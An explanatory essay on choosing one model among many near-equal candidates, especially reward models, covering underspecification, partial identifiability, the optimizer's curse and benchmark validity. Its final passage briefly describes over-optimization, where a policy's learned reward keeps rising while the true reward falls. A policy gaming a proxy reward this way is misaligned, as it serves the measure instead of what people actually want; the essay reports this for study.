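# Choosing one model from many near-equal candidates when the objective is incomplete

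## Many models that fit the objective about equally well

Machine learning produces a model by search. A developer chooses a family of possible models, gathers data, and runs an algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) until a score stops improving. The score, or objective, is usually a loss, which measures error, so lower is better. The developer then checks the loss, or a related figure such as accuracy, on held-out data not used in training.

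This search often has no single answer. If the developer runs the same recipe again, they get a different model with practically the same loss, and the two can behave quite differently on inputs that the data did not cover. Someone then has to choose, and the usual choice is the model with the lowest loss. Other options are to take a central candidate, such as the medoid, which has the smallest total distance to the others; to follow a worst-case rule, which gives weight to the most pessimistic candidate; to run a further test; or to keep several models. How well each option works depends a good deal on why the candidates came out nearly equal.

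The choice matters especially for AI systems that learn from human judgement, which use two models, a policy and a reward model. The policy acts or answers, for example by moving a robot arm or writing a summary. The reward model predicts how good people would judge an output to be, and developers use it to train the policy or filter its outputs. The simplest filter is best-of-N, which draws N outputs from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

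Reward models usually learn from comparisons in which a person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Training fits a reward r under the assumption of the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer answer b to answer a with probability 1 / (1 + exp(r(a) − r(b))). The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the fitted model gave to the choice the person made. A model that gives every choice a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693.

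### One recipe, many models

Part of the variety comes from randomness in training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. A seed is the number that fixes this randomness, and changing it gives a different model from the same training procedure. Resampling the data has a similar effect. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) combined the two. Each reward model started from the same pretrained language model but had its own random final layer, and for each model, each data point was either counted twice or left out, with equal probability.

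Leo Breiman, a statistician, named the phenomenon the Rashomon Effect in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's film about irreconcilable accounts of one murder. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, quotes his description of it: many different equations "giving about the same minimum error rate". Later work added a tolerance. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, take a baseline model f₀ and define its Rashomon set as every model f in the family for which

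L(f) ≤ L(f₀) + ε,

where L is the loss and ε the tolerance. A plainer name is the near-equal set: the candidates whose scores differ by less than the evidence can separate, or by less than anyone cares about. These are two different grounds for choosing ε. The first shrinks as test data accumulate and the second does not.

Nobody can list every model in this set for a neural network. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) describes the usual substitute, which is to repeatedly retrain from new random starts, discarding models that miss the tolerance, until enough remain. The resulting sample may not be representative of the full set.

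Models that differ only in their random seed can still vary a lot. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many predictors with similar expected loss. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, changing only the seed. On the ordinary ImageNet test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

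The same team also counted how often two copies gave different labels to the same image. The copies disagreed on 16 per cent of images in ImageNet and 51 per cent in ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. Two classifiers can each be wrong on about a quarter of the ImageNet images, but on different ones, so equal accuracy does not imply equal answers even on the data used to measure it.

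Reward models behave in much the same way. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in seed, then fine-tuned each of them five times, again varying only the seed, which produced 25 reward models for each task and model size. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the largest size averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 outputs, they picked different ones more than half the time. Near-ties among 16 similar summaries probably explain some of this disagreement but not all of it, because reward models with other pretraining seeds gave the chosen outputs clearly lower rewards than did models with the same pretraining seed as the one that picked them. Agreement fell further after reinforcement learning tuned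 a policy to one of the reward models.

Changing the starting model can shift something in a reward model that looks very much like values. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten high-ranking open reward models score every token in their vocabularies (a token is a word or a fragment of one) as a reply to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data, starting one from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. Variants of "Love" scored highest with the Gemma-based model and variants of "Freedom" with the Llama-based one. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) then trained their own reward models from the two bases with identical data and settings, and the same difference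 appeared and persisted. The models in these pairs differ by more than a random seed and may not have had equal losses, but they show how much the preference data can leave for the starting model to determine.

Multiplicity can also be harmless. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) examined policies that imitate the same expert and act identically but differ in their internal representations. Someone who cares only about behaviour in that environment can pick any of them without loss. This differs from the case where an objective for a sequence of decisions has several optimal policies, which may take different routes.

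### Why the differences appear off the tested data

D'Amour and colleagues use a two-parameter model of an epidemic as an introductory example. The parameters are β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the average number of days they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early case counts reveal only that difference. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 5 and β = 0.35 with D = 20 both give a growth rate of 0.3 a day and fit the early data equally well. But at the epidemic's peak, about 23 per cent of the population is infected at once with the first pair of values, and about 58 per cent with the second. D'Amour and colleagues show two fits whose predicted peaks are orders of magnitude apart. In their simulations, the value of D at which the fitting procedure happened to start determined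 the forecast.

Neural networks have the same problem, but with many more parameters. The training data determine some combinations of parameters, and the random seed determines much of the rest. The combinations that the data don't determine hardly matter while new inputs resemble the training inputs, but they start to matter when the inputs change. Optimising a policy against a reward model changes the reward model's inputs, because the policy moves towards outputs that earn high reward.

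### Several rewards behind the same feedback

In reward learning, this ambiguity can be defined more exactly. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats each piece of feedback as a constraint on the unknown true reward. For example, if a person judges one course of action to be no better than another, the constraint rules out every reward function that gives the first a higher total reward. The feasible set contains all the reward functions that satisfy every constraint. More feedback can shrink this set but never enlarge it. Lazzati and Metelli observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of the set and treat it as the true reward.

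Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the common kinds of feedback don't narrow the set to a single reward, even in the limit of infinite data, so the reward is only partially identifiable. In an invented example, an action leads to outcome s or outcome t with equal chance. Reward R gives 1 for either outcome, while reward R′ gives 2 for s and 0 for t. The action's expected reward is 1 under both, so an expert who maximises expected reward acts the same way under both, and no number of demonstrations will separate R from R′. In another environment, where the action always leads to t, its expected reward is still 1 under R but 0 under R′.

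Skalse and colleagues prove that if the data fix only the average reward of each action, the learned reward can take any value wherever the new environment responds to actions differently from the original environment. This result requires that rewards can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself. They also show that the ambiguity is harmless only if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Most of the data sources they examine meet this condition when the use is computing an optimal policy in the original environment.

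The Bradley–Terry formula for comparisons contains only the difference r(a) − r(b), so adding the same constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the loss. This doesn't harm the policy, because the best answer stays the best, but the raw scores of two reward models aren't comparable until the constant is fixed. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed it by adding a small penalty that pulls the rewards towards zero. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also reports substantial differences beyond a constant offset among ten reward models trained on the same data.

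The feasible set contains the reward functions consistent with the feedback, without ranking them by likelihood. Members of the near-equal set can differ slightly in score. Because people's comparisons contain mistakes and contradictions, hardly any reward function agrees with all of them, so in practice a developer mostly has a near-equal set.

A posterior weights the candidates by giving a probability distribution over them after the data have been seen. Under Bayes' rule, the odds between two candidates after seeing the data equal the prior odds times the ratio of the probabilities that the two assigned to the data. When two candidates explain the data equally well, that ratio is 1, so the odds stay where the prior assumptions put them. Computing a posterior over large networks is impractical, so *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* used its handful of differently seeded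 models as a rough approximation.

### Noise and omission

A score can fail to single out a model because it is noisy. The loss is computed on a finite sample of test items, and another sample would have given a slightly different number. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of robot-arm policies, reports that the same saved model does not score the same twice. With one pretrained policy, π0.5, one seed succeeded in 98 of 150 trials (65 per cent) and another in 32 of 50 (64 per cent), which gives no reason to prefer either. With another recipe, one seed succeeded in 6 of 10 trials and another in none, and the second scored 0 of 10 again when re-tested. Ten trials are few, but the repeated zero suggests a real difference between the models. More testing reduces the noise, but halving the standard error takes four times as many trials.

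An objective can also be incomplete, meaning that it leaves out part of what the model's users want. Fixing this takes a different kind of data, not more of the same. In the pure case of the two rewards R and R′, one direct comparison between the outcomes s and t would be enough. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) provides a practical case. It found that a reward model's accuracy alone didn't reliably predict how much a policy improved by training on it. How widely the rewards varied over the policy's initial outputs was a much better predictor. A developer who ranks reward models by accuracy doesn't measure that variation, however many comparisons they use.

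The word "noise" can blur the distinction, because people also use it for chance in the training run. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a policy on a reward for accuracy with three different seeds and measured a behavioural quantity called the dependence gap. The gap was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, each statistically significant within its own run. The paper warns that conclusions from a single run may reflect optimisation noise. But a larger test set would only measure each value more precisely, without bringing the three closer together. The differences between them reflect what the objective left open, so they belong under omission.

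Rudin argues that noise makes a larger share of models look about equally good when identical inputs can lead to different outcomes, as in medical or financial records. She expects less of the Rashomon Effect when the answers are clear-cut, such as whether a photograph contains a chair. The ResNet-50 copies suggest that the effect can be large there too, at least once the photographs change.

### Why people often want one model

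Producing and keeping many models takes a lot of compute and storage. The ten reward models in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* needed roughly 90 GB of storage, although each had only about two billion parameters. The most varied sets take the most compute, because varying the pretraining seed requires a separate pretraining run for each model.

An auditor also needs a fixed system to examine. To cover one prompt, the token-by-token search by Christian and colleagues required about 128,000 scores for a Llama-based model, or 256,000 for a Gemma-based one. An auditor would have to repeat that search for every model in service. If the system switches between models or blends them, the auditor must examine the switching or the blend as well.

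Accountability is a reason to deploy a single model, but also a reason to examine the alternatives. With one model in place, a rejected loan applicant can ask why and get an answer that will still be true next week. Heilmann and colleagues point out that this answer may leave out the fact that equally valid models disagree about the applicant. If they do, the outcome depended on which model somebody happened to pick, and the applicant has grounds to contest it. Jain and colleagues, unlike some writers, do not consider such a pick arbitrary, because they call a model arbitrary only when it fails to serve the decision-maker's purposes, and a near-equal model serves them by construction. They accept that relying on a single model can still be unfair, for example when many institutions use the same one and turn down the same people. In American credit, employment and housing, developers may even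 have a legal duty to search for an equally accurate model that discriminates less.

### Five reward models

A small invented example is enough to compare the possible choices. A developer has five reward models, A to E, trained with the same recipe. Each loss in the table has a standard error of 0.010. Columns w to z show the reward each model gives to four behaviours available to a policy.

| Model | Loss | w | x | y | z | Highest reward |
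|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.400 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 4 | x |
| B | 0.402 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 6 | y |
| C | 0.403 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 | y |
| D | 0.404 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 7 | z |
| E | 0.405 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 5 | y |

The table contains both losses and rewards, so "lowest-scoring" is ambiguous. Here it means the model with the lowest loss on the objective, which is A, even though A gives x a reward of 9, as high as any in the table. "Best-scoring candidate" is a clearer term.

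The five models are nearly equal by any ordinary standard. If the losses are Bradley–Terry losses, the geometric mean of the probabilities A gave to people's actual choices was 67.0 per cent, and E's was 66.7 per cent. The gap between A and E is half of one standard error. If the errors are independent, the developer would need about 32 times as much test data to make that gap two standard errors wide, and about 200 times as much for the gap between A and B. Testing all five on the same items can reduce those figures, because items that are equally hard for every model cancel out of the difference, but the example assumes that the developer has only the numbers shown.

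All five models give w a reward of 5, as one might expect for a behaviour that is common in the feedback, which also makes their scores comparable. Their rewards for the other behaviours differ. A policy that maximised A's reward would choose x, one that maximised D's would choose z, and one that maximised B's, C's or E's would choose y. A gives x a 9, while D gives it a 2, the lowest reward in the table. Enough test data would show which of the five models has the lowest loss, but if nobody compared anything like x with an alternative, both of these rewards for x are extrapolations that the loss does not check.

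## The case for the best-scoring candidate

For the developer with five reward models, the loss column is the only evidence about which model is better. If the developer has to pick one today, that evidence favours A, and choosing another model means giving up a small expected advantage on the objective. There can be good reasons to do that, such as wanting a simpler or fairer model, but the score doesn't provide them.

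The rule is also easy to audit. An auditor who has the candidates, the test items and the recorded losses can recompute every loss and check that the developer deployed the model with the lowest. The rule doesn't require anyone to choose a prior, a measure of distance between models or a degree of caution, any of which a developer could adjust until a favoured model won. The developer could still cheat by training models from new seeds until one got a flattering score, so the auditor should also check that the developer fixed the list of candidates and the test set in advance.

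### When only an exact hit counts

Decision theory gives the rule a formal justification. Suppose exactly one candidate is right, and the posterior gives candidate i a probability pᵢ of being that one. Suppose also that the developer gains 1 by picking the right candidate and 0 by picking any other. Statisticians call this payoff 0–1 utility or, when they count it as a cost, 0–1 loss. Picking candidate i then has an expected payoff of

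1 × pᵢ + 0 × (1 − pᵢ) = pᵢ,

so the best choice is the candidate with the highest posterior probability, the MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimate. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the same derivation and recommends this utility mainly for problems where the unknown can take only separate values, as it can here.

The Bradley–Terry loss averages −log p, so the model with the lowest loss gave the observed data the highest probability, which makes it the maximum-likelihood estimate. *Estimation in Discrete Parameter Models* (2012) points out that under a uniform prior this is also the MAP estimate, the most probable candidate given the data. If the priors are unequal, a candidate with a higher loss may be more probable.

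A choice that is optimal in this sense can still be more likely wrong than right. If A had a posterior probability of 0.24 and each of the other four models had 0.19, A would be the best choice but would have a 76 per cent chance of being wrong.

0–1 utility is also an odd payoff for reward models because it treats all mistakes as equally bad. That suits a problem like finding which of five keys opens a lock, but some mistakes in choosing a reward model are worse than others. If C is right and the developer picks B, the policy chooses y, which is also the best option under C, so nothing is lost. If D is right and the developer picks A, the policy chooses x, which is worth 2 under D, when it could have chosen an option worth 7. Other payoffs lead to other choices, and researchers disagree about whether the most probable reward or the mean reward works better.

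When the unknown is continuous, like the parameters of a neural network, the probability of guessing it exactly is zero. Textbooks often get around this by counting any guess within a small distance as a hit and letting that distance shrink to zero. *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators* (2016) shows that this argument fails in general, because the best guesses for smaller and smaller distances need not approach the guess that is best in the limit. A developer choosing from a finite list of trained models doesn't face this problem.

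### What more data can settle

If the true model is on the list, the best-scoring candidate will usually be the true one given enough data. The true model has the lowest expected log loss, and a measured loss approaches its expected value as the test set grows. If the true model's expected loss is lower than a rival's by d per item, the odds in its favour grow roughly as exp(nd), where n is the number of items. Jiang and Li (2015), in *On Bayesian Oracle Properties*, compare the MAP model, which has the highest posterior probability, with an "oracle" who knows which model is true. When the posterior probability of the true model tends to 1, conclusions drawn from the MAP model become as good as the oracle's.

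This argument breaks down when d is zero. Jiang and Li illustrate this with a researcher who wants the mean of a quantity but knows only a lower and an upper limit for each case. The limits average −0.1 and 0.3, so any mean between those two figures fits perfectly. If the true mean is 0.1, a model that fixes the mean at 0 still achieves the best possible score, and more data of the same kind will never reveal the error. Jiang and Li conclude that picking one model is less reliable here than averaging over all the models that achieve that score, and they warn against breaking the tie with a prior that favours the simplest. The same problem arises with the rewards R and R′ from the earlier example, which no number of demonstrations can separate.

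The best-scoring candidate also comes with a guarantee that doesn't require any candidate to be true. Suppose a developer fixes k candidates and tests each on n independent cases, with a loss between 0 and 1 per case, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that one candidate's measured loss is more than t away from its true loss is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). The chance that this happens to at least one of the k candidates is at most k times as large. Setting that figure equal to a small probability δ gives

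t = √(log(2k/δ) / 2n).

When every measured loss is within t of the truth, the winner's true loss is at most t above its measured loss. The winner's measured loss is no higher than that of the truly best candidate, whose measured loss is in turn at most t above its true loss. So, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L(winner) ≤ L(best) + 2t = L(best) + √(2 log(2k/δ) / n).

With 5 candidates, 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the winner's true error rate is within 3.3 percentage points of the best. With 50 candidates, the margin rises only to 3.9 points, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. A developer can therefore compare many candidates without weakening the guarantee much.

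But the guarantee is nearly as good for the runners-up. By the same steps, a candidate whose measured loss is ε above the winner's has a true loss at most 2t + ε above the best. A model half a point behind the winner would be within 3.8 points of the best, compared with 3.3 for the winner. The guarantee also covers only new cases from the same source as the test cases, which is a serious limit for a reward model that will judge outputs unlike those in its test set.

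### The optimizer's curse

The winning candidate's score tends to overstate its quality, even when each candidate's score is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who take value estimates at face value and pick the highest should expect to be disappointed. The option with the highest estimate is likely to be good, but its estimate is also likely to be too high.

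The size of the effect is easy to work out when the candidates are truly equal. Let k models share the same true loss μ, and let each measured loss be μ + σz, where σ is the standard error and z is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The winner is the model with the lowest draw. Its expected measured loss is

μ − σ·m(k),

where m(k) is the expected maximum of k standard normal draws. This is about 0.85 for three candidates, 1.16 for five and 2.25 for fifty. Training more seeds therefore makes the winner look better without making it any better.

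If five models were equally good and their measured losses had independent standard errors of 0.010, the lowest measured loss would be, on average, about 0.012 below that model's true loss. Model A's loss of 0.400 is only 0.0028 below the five reward models' average of 0.4028, which is a smaller gap than chance alone would usually produce.

The curse weakens as the true differences grow, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed an error in their simulation of three options whose true values are equally spaced. When the spacing is 0.2 standard errors, the option with the highest estimate is the best one 42 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for a random pick, and the expected disappointment is 0.84 standard errors. When the spacing is one standard error, the option with the highest estimate is the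 best one 73 per cent of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54 rather than the 0.22 originally reported. At three standard errors, it is the best one 98 per cent of the time and the expected disappointment is almost zero. Neighbouring losses among the five reward models are only 0.1 to 0.2 standard errors apart.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates with Bayesian methods. In the simplest version, the candidates' true losses vary around a mean M with variance τ², and the measurement noise has variance σ². The expected true loss of a candidate with measured loss x is then

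M + s(x − M), where s = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The shrinkage factor s is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. It is close to 1 when the noise is small, which leaves the scores almost unchanged, and close to 0 when noise dominates, which moves every score almost all the way to the mean. Since τ is unknown, a hierarchical analysis estimates it from the spread of the candidates' scores. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler used this kind of analysis, as did a similar paper a year later.

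Suppose the true losses of models from the developer's recipe have a standard deviation of 0.002. With a standard error of 0.010, the shrinkage factor is 0.000004 / 0.000104, or about 0.04. A's estimated lead over E shrinks from 0.005 to 0.0002, and over B from 0.002 to 0.00008. Under these assumptions, the probability that A is truly better on the objective is 53 per cent against E and 51 per cent against B.

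A supporter of the best-scoring candidate can accept all of this and still choose A. The same factor shrinks every score, so the order doesn't change, and 51 per cent is more than half. The order can change if the developer tested some candidates on fewer items, because noisier scores shrink further. But shrinkage does remove any strong reason to insist on A. If another consideration favours E, choosing E raises the expected loss by 0.0002.

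### Testing on the same items

Those figures assume independent errors. A developer can usually do better by testing every model on the same items and subtracting one model's loss from another's item by item, which removes the error that the models share. If two models each have a standard error of σ and their errors have correlation ρ, the standard error of the difference is

σ√(2(1 − ρ)).

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this paired analysis where practicable, and gives an example in which it cuts the variance of the difference by a third. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) considers a 164-question test on which models score about 50 per cent. Without pairing, the difference between two models must be 11 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to 4.

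Models from a single recipe should agree on which items are hard more than unrelated models do, so pairing should help more when comparing them. If each loss had an independent standard error of 0.010, five equally good models would typically span about 0.023. The five losses in the example span only 0.005, as one would expect if the models shared most of their error. With a correlation of 0.98, the standard error of the difference between A and E would fall from 0.014 to 0.002. The shrinkage factor for comparisons among the five would rise to about two thirds, and the probability that A is truly better would rise to 98 per cent against E and about 79 per cent against B.

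A lead that looks worthless in a table of averages may be real, so a developer who wants to rely on the best score should record the loss on every item. The developer should also check the standard errors, because *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small. Counting related items as independent can make them wrong. When a test includes several paraphrases of each question, the paper resamples whole questions instead of single paraphrases.

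Even a certain lead on the objective, though, would be no evidence for the 9 that A gives to x.

### How much seeds really differ

The shrinkage factor depends on how much models from one recipe truly differ, which Jordan (2023) measured directly in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*. He trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using four training lengths and 60,000 runs at each length. Runs of the same length differed only in the seed. After the longest training, the average accuracy was 94.42 per cent and some runs exceeded 95 per cent, a difference that would normally be considered a worthwhile improvement.

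To test whether the highest-scoring runs were better models, Jordan split the test set in half. The top quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other half, and the best run on the first half was not above average on the second. He explains this by showing that the runs make nearly independent errors. For example, 36.2 per cent of runs classified one photograph correctly, and 60.7 per cent classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97 per cent of runs would get both right, and 21.83 per cent did. Each run gets a different selection of difficult photographs right, and some runs happen to get more of the ones in the test set.

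Jordan also estimated how much the runs would differ on an unlimited supply of similar data. The last column below is the shrinkage factor calculated from his figures. BERT is a family of language models, which he fine-tuned 1,000 times per model size to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

| Training recipe | Standard deviation on the test set (points) | Estimated true standard deviation (points) | Shrinkage factor |
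|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, short training | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, full training | 0.149 | 0.033 | 0.05 |
| BERT-base | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| BERT-large | 2.24 | 2.08 | 0.86 |

With full training on CIFAR-10, the best of 50 seeds would appear about 0.34 points better than average on the test set, but its real advantage would be less than 0.02 points, so picking the best run would be close to useless. Fine-tuning BERT-large is unstable and sometimes goes badly wrong. Most of the variation between its runs is real, and Jordan supports fine-tuning it several times and keeping the best run. A developer can tell which case applies by splitting the test data in half and checking whether the candidates that lead on one half also lead on the other.

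Models trained with different seeds differ much more on data unlike the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 larger classifiers on ImageNet and estimated a true standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary validation photographs but 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. As with the pixelated photographs in D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, a score on ordinary photographs isn't designed to detect these differences.

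Some properties vary so much between seeds that testing them directly would be worthwhile. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often a proof could guarantee that small changes to an input would leave the classifier's answer the same. Across ten seeds, the standard deviation was as high as 28.8 points. The correlation between seeds' results on two sets of test data was 96.3 per cent in one case and 45.5 per cent in another, compared with 3.1 per cent for accuracy in Jordan's work. The best-scoring seed on such a test may really be better, but according to the paper its lead does not reliably carry over.

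### Fifty equally valid medical models

A medical imaging study shows what the usual selection rule does when the test sets are of ordinary size. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) combined four network architectures with five kinds of image, including chest X-rays, abdominal CT scans and breast ultrasounds. For each of the 20 combinations, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting parameters of the last layer. They used another 500 models to test the effect of network size.

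The most accurate model in each group of 50 served as the reference. Only two of the 1,000 models in the main experiment had an accuracy low enough for a test at the 5 per cent level to reject the idea that the model and its reference had equal true error rates. Both came from the same combination, and neither was extreme enough for a developer to have spotted it by eye. Yet accuracies within a group differed by as much as 16 per cent.

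The usual rule is to keep the model with the highest accuracy on a validation set. Lockfisch and colleagues found that validation accuracy poorly predicted test accuracy within groups of near-equal models, and models that did well on one set often did worse on the other. The model trained with the seed they had used to tune the training settings did not stand out on either set. They conclude that choosing the model with the top validation score is arbitrary and potentially harmful to patients who get worse predictions from it.

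The evidence supports the first part of that conclusion better than the second. If the models are equally good on average, the top scorer is no worse than any other, and a patient who would have done better under model 17 is matched by one who would have done worse. The harm comes from treating the top scorer's answer as settled when the other models disagree about the patient. The models disagreed on 1.2 per cent of the images in the most stable combination and 50 per cent in the least stable.

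Some of these models may also truly differ. The smallest dataset had only 546 training images, and failing to tell models apart on a small test set doesn't show that they are equal. The main statistical test is less sensitive than a paired test because it compares overall accuracies.

The same study supports pursuing a better score when the available improvement is large. Moving from a small network to a larger one of the same family raised average accuracy by 4.4 points on both the retinal scans and the breast ultrasounds. The share of images on which all 50 models agreed rose by 9.9 points for the retinal scans and 12.8 for the ultrasounds. On the three other kinds of image, accuracy and overall agreement barely changed. Better recipes can therefore reduce disagreement between seeds, which picking the top seed can't do.

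### When seeds seem to have different strengths

A developer who can't find a single best model may suspect that each seed is best at something. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, devised a test of whether such strengths are real. They trained five policies from one seven-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. All five were trained on the same 400 geometry problems, and only the seed differed. Each policy then answered each of 240 new problems 16 times.

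A problem counted as covered when a policy's success rate on it was at least 10 per cent, which means at least two correct answers out of 16. A hypothetical selector that used the policy with the highest measured success rate on each problem covered 11.3 percentage points more of the problems than the best single policy. The optimizer's curse makes the benefit of choosing the right seed for each problem look larger than it is, because the selector picks the highest of five noisy success rates on each of the 240 problems.

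The test pools all 80 answers to a problem and deals them at random into five groups of 16, as if the policies were interchangeable. In one example, the five policies gave 10 correct answers in total, and the best policy gave 4, where an equal share would be 2. Random dealing would put at least 4 of the 10 correct answers in some group about half the time, so the best policy's score may not reflect a strength on that problem.

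Across all the problems, the observed gap was 11.3 points, while 2,000 random deals produced an average gap of 9.6. The difference was not significant (p = 0.074), even under a second version of the test that allowed some policies to be better overall (p = 0.063). When Cakiroglu and colleagues chose the policies using half of the answers and scored them on the other half, the gap fell to 2.0 points. With 64 new answers per policy, the observed gap was 5.8 points and random dealing produced a gap of 4.7.

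In the same experiment, one of the five seeds led the others on the validation problems by about 7 points of coverage at low success thresholds. On the test problems, the policy chosen by validation did no better than picking one of the five policies at random for each answer. The estimated difference, averaged over a range of thresholds, was zero (95 per cent interval −2.0 to +1.5 points).

These results don't prove that the seeds are identical. In simulations where the true gap was about 5 points, the tests detected it only half the time. They did detect real differences when Cakiroglu and colleagues trained policies on different datasets with a stronger recipe. A system that chose a policy for each problem then did somewhat better, though only at high thresholds. The tests need only stored answers, so a developer can run them before spending money on exploiting differences that may be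 noise.

### Where a top benchmark score helps

Reward models have their own benchmarks, and developers often choose the model with the highest score. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built one such benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, with 1,865 prompts covering factuality, mathematics, safety and other areas. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. They then checked whether a high score leads to good results in use.

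In best-of-N it does. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers from the same policy, on seven established tests. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it chose was 0.87. The two tasks are very similar, since both consist of picking the best of several finished answers. (Whether one top-scoring judge picks better than a vote among several is a separate matter.)

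A high correlation over 113 models of widely varying quality doesn't mean a benchmark can rank the top few. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) show this for a related choice in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*. They trained reward models from 40 language models and tested how well the language models' scores on existing benchmarks predicted the results. Several correlations were 0.8 or higher, yet the models at the top of a benchmark overlapped relatively little with those that made the best reward models. Benchmarks of this kind are good at ruling out weak candidates, but a near-equal set has already had its weak candidates removed.

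Policy-gradient training instead uses the reward model's scores to adjust the policy's parameters, making outputs with above-average rewards more likely. Malik and colleagues used PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, to train the same policy with 17 reward models. The policy initially averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Low scores on the RewardBench 2 benchmark roughly predicted poor results, but all the reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on it brought the policy's average to about 60.3, which a simpler training method also achieved with the same preference data.

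The exceptions were reward models built from a different starting model than the policy, or trained on prompts unlike those used with PPO. Some of these had top benchmark scores but often failed to improve the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the top model's recipe to their own starting model instead of using the finished model. The evidence for a recipe has to allow for variation between seeds, which *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found to be roughly twice as large as the sampling error usually quoted. This variation is noise when a developer is choosing a recipe, but it is part of what they want to measure when choosing among finished models.

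### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* explains part of this gap mathematically. A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it ranks outputs, but policy-gradient training also depends on how far apart the rewards are. Suppose a policy gives three answers equally often, and one reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 while another scores them 0, 0.5 and 1. Both rank the answers in the same order, so they have the same accuracy and make the same choice in best-of-N. But the variance of the second model's rewards is 2,500 times as large, and the first model gives the training algorithm almost no signal to learn from.

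Multiplying all the rewards by a constant would fix this example, but not a reward model that separates answers widely in general and gives similar rewards to the ones this policy tends to produce. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower limit on the training time is 10 times higher, however accurate the reward model is. The same reward model can have high variance with one policy and low variance with another, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

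The experiments used a strong public reward model's scores as the "true reward", standing in for people's actual preferences. The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on several rewards, all normalised to the same scale. Five came from reward models that correctly ranked between 59 and 66 per cent of pairs of the language model's own outputs. The researchers made a sixth by shrinking the differences between the true rewards, so it ranked every pair correctly, but its variance was only 0.111, against 0.314 to 0.630 for the five. This perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, and an average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94.

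The sixth reward model is artificial and makes accuracy look worse than it would among ordinary candidates. The comparison also covers only a handful of reward models and fairly short training. With longer training, policies that learned from the less accurate models stopped improving sooner, and their true reward could fall while the learned reward kept rising (over-optimization). Accuracy gives some protection against that. High variance alone isn't enough. In a test of four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own reward, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise to match.

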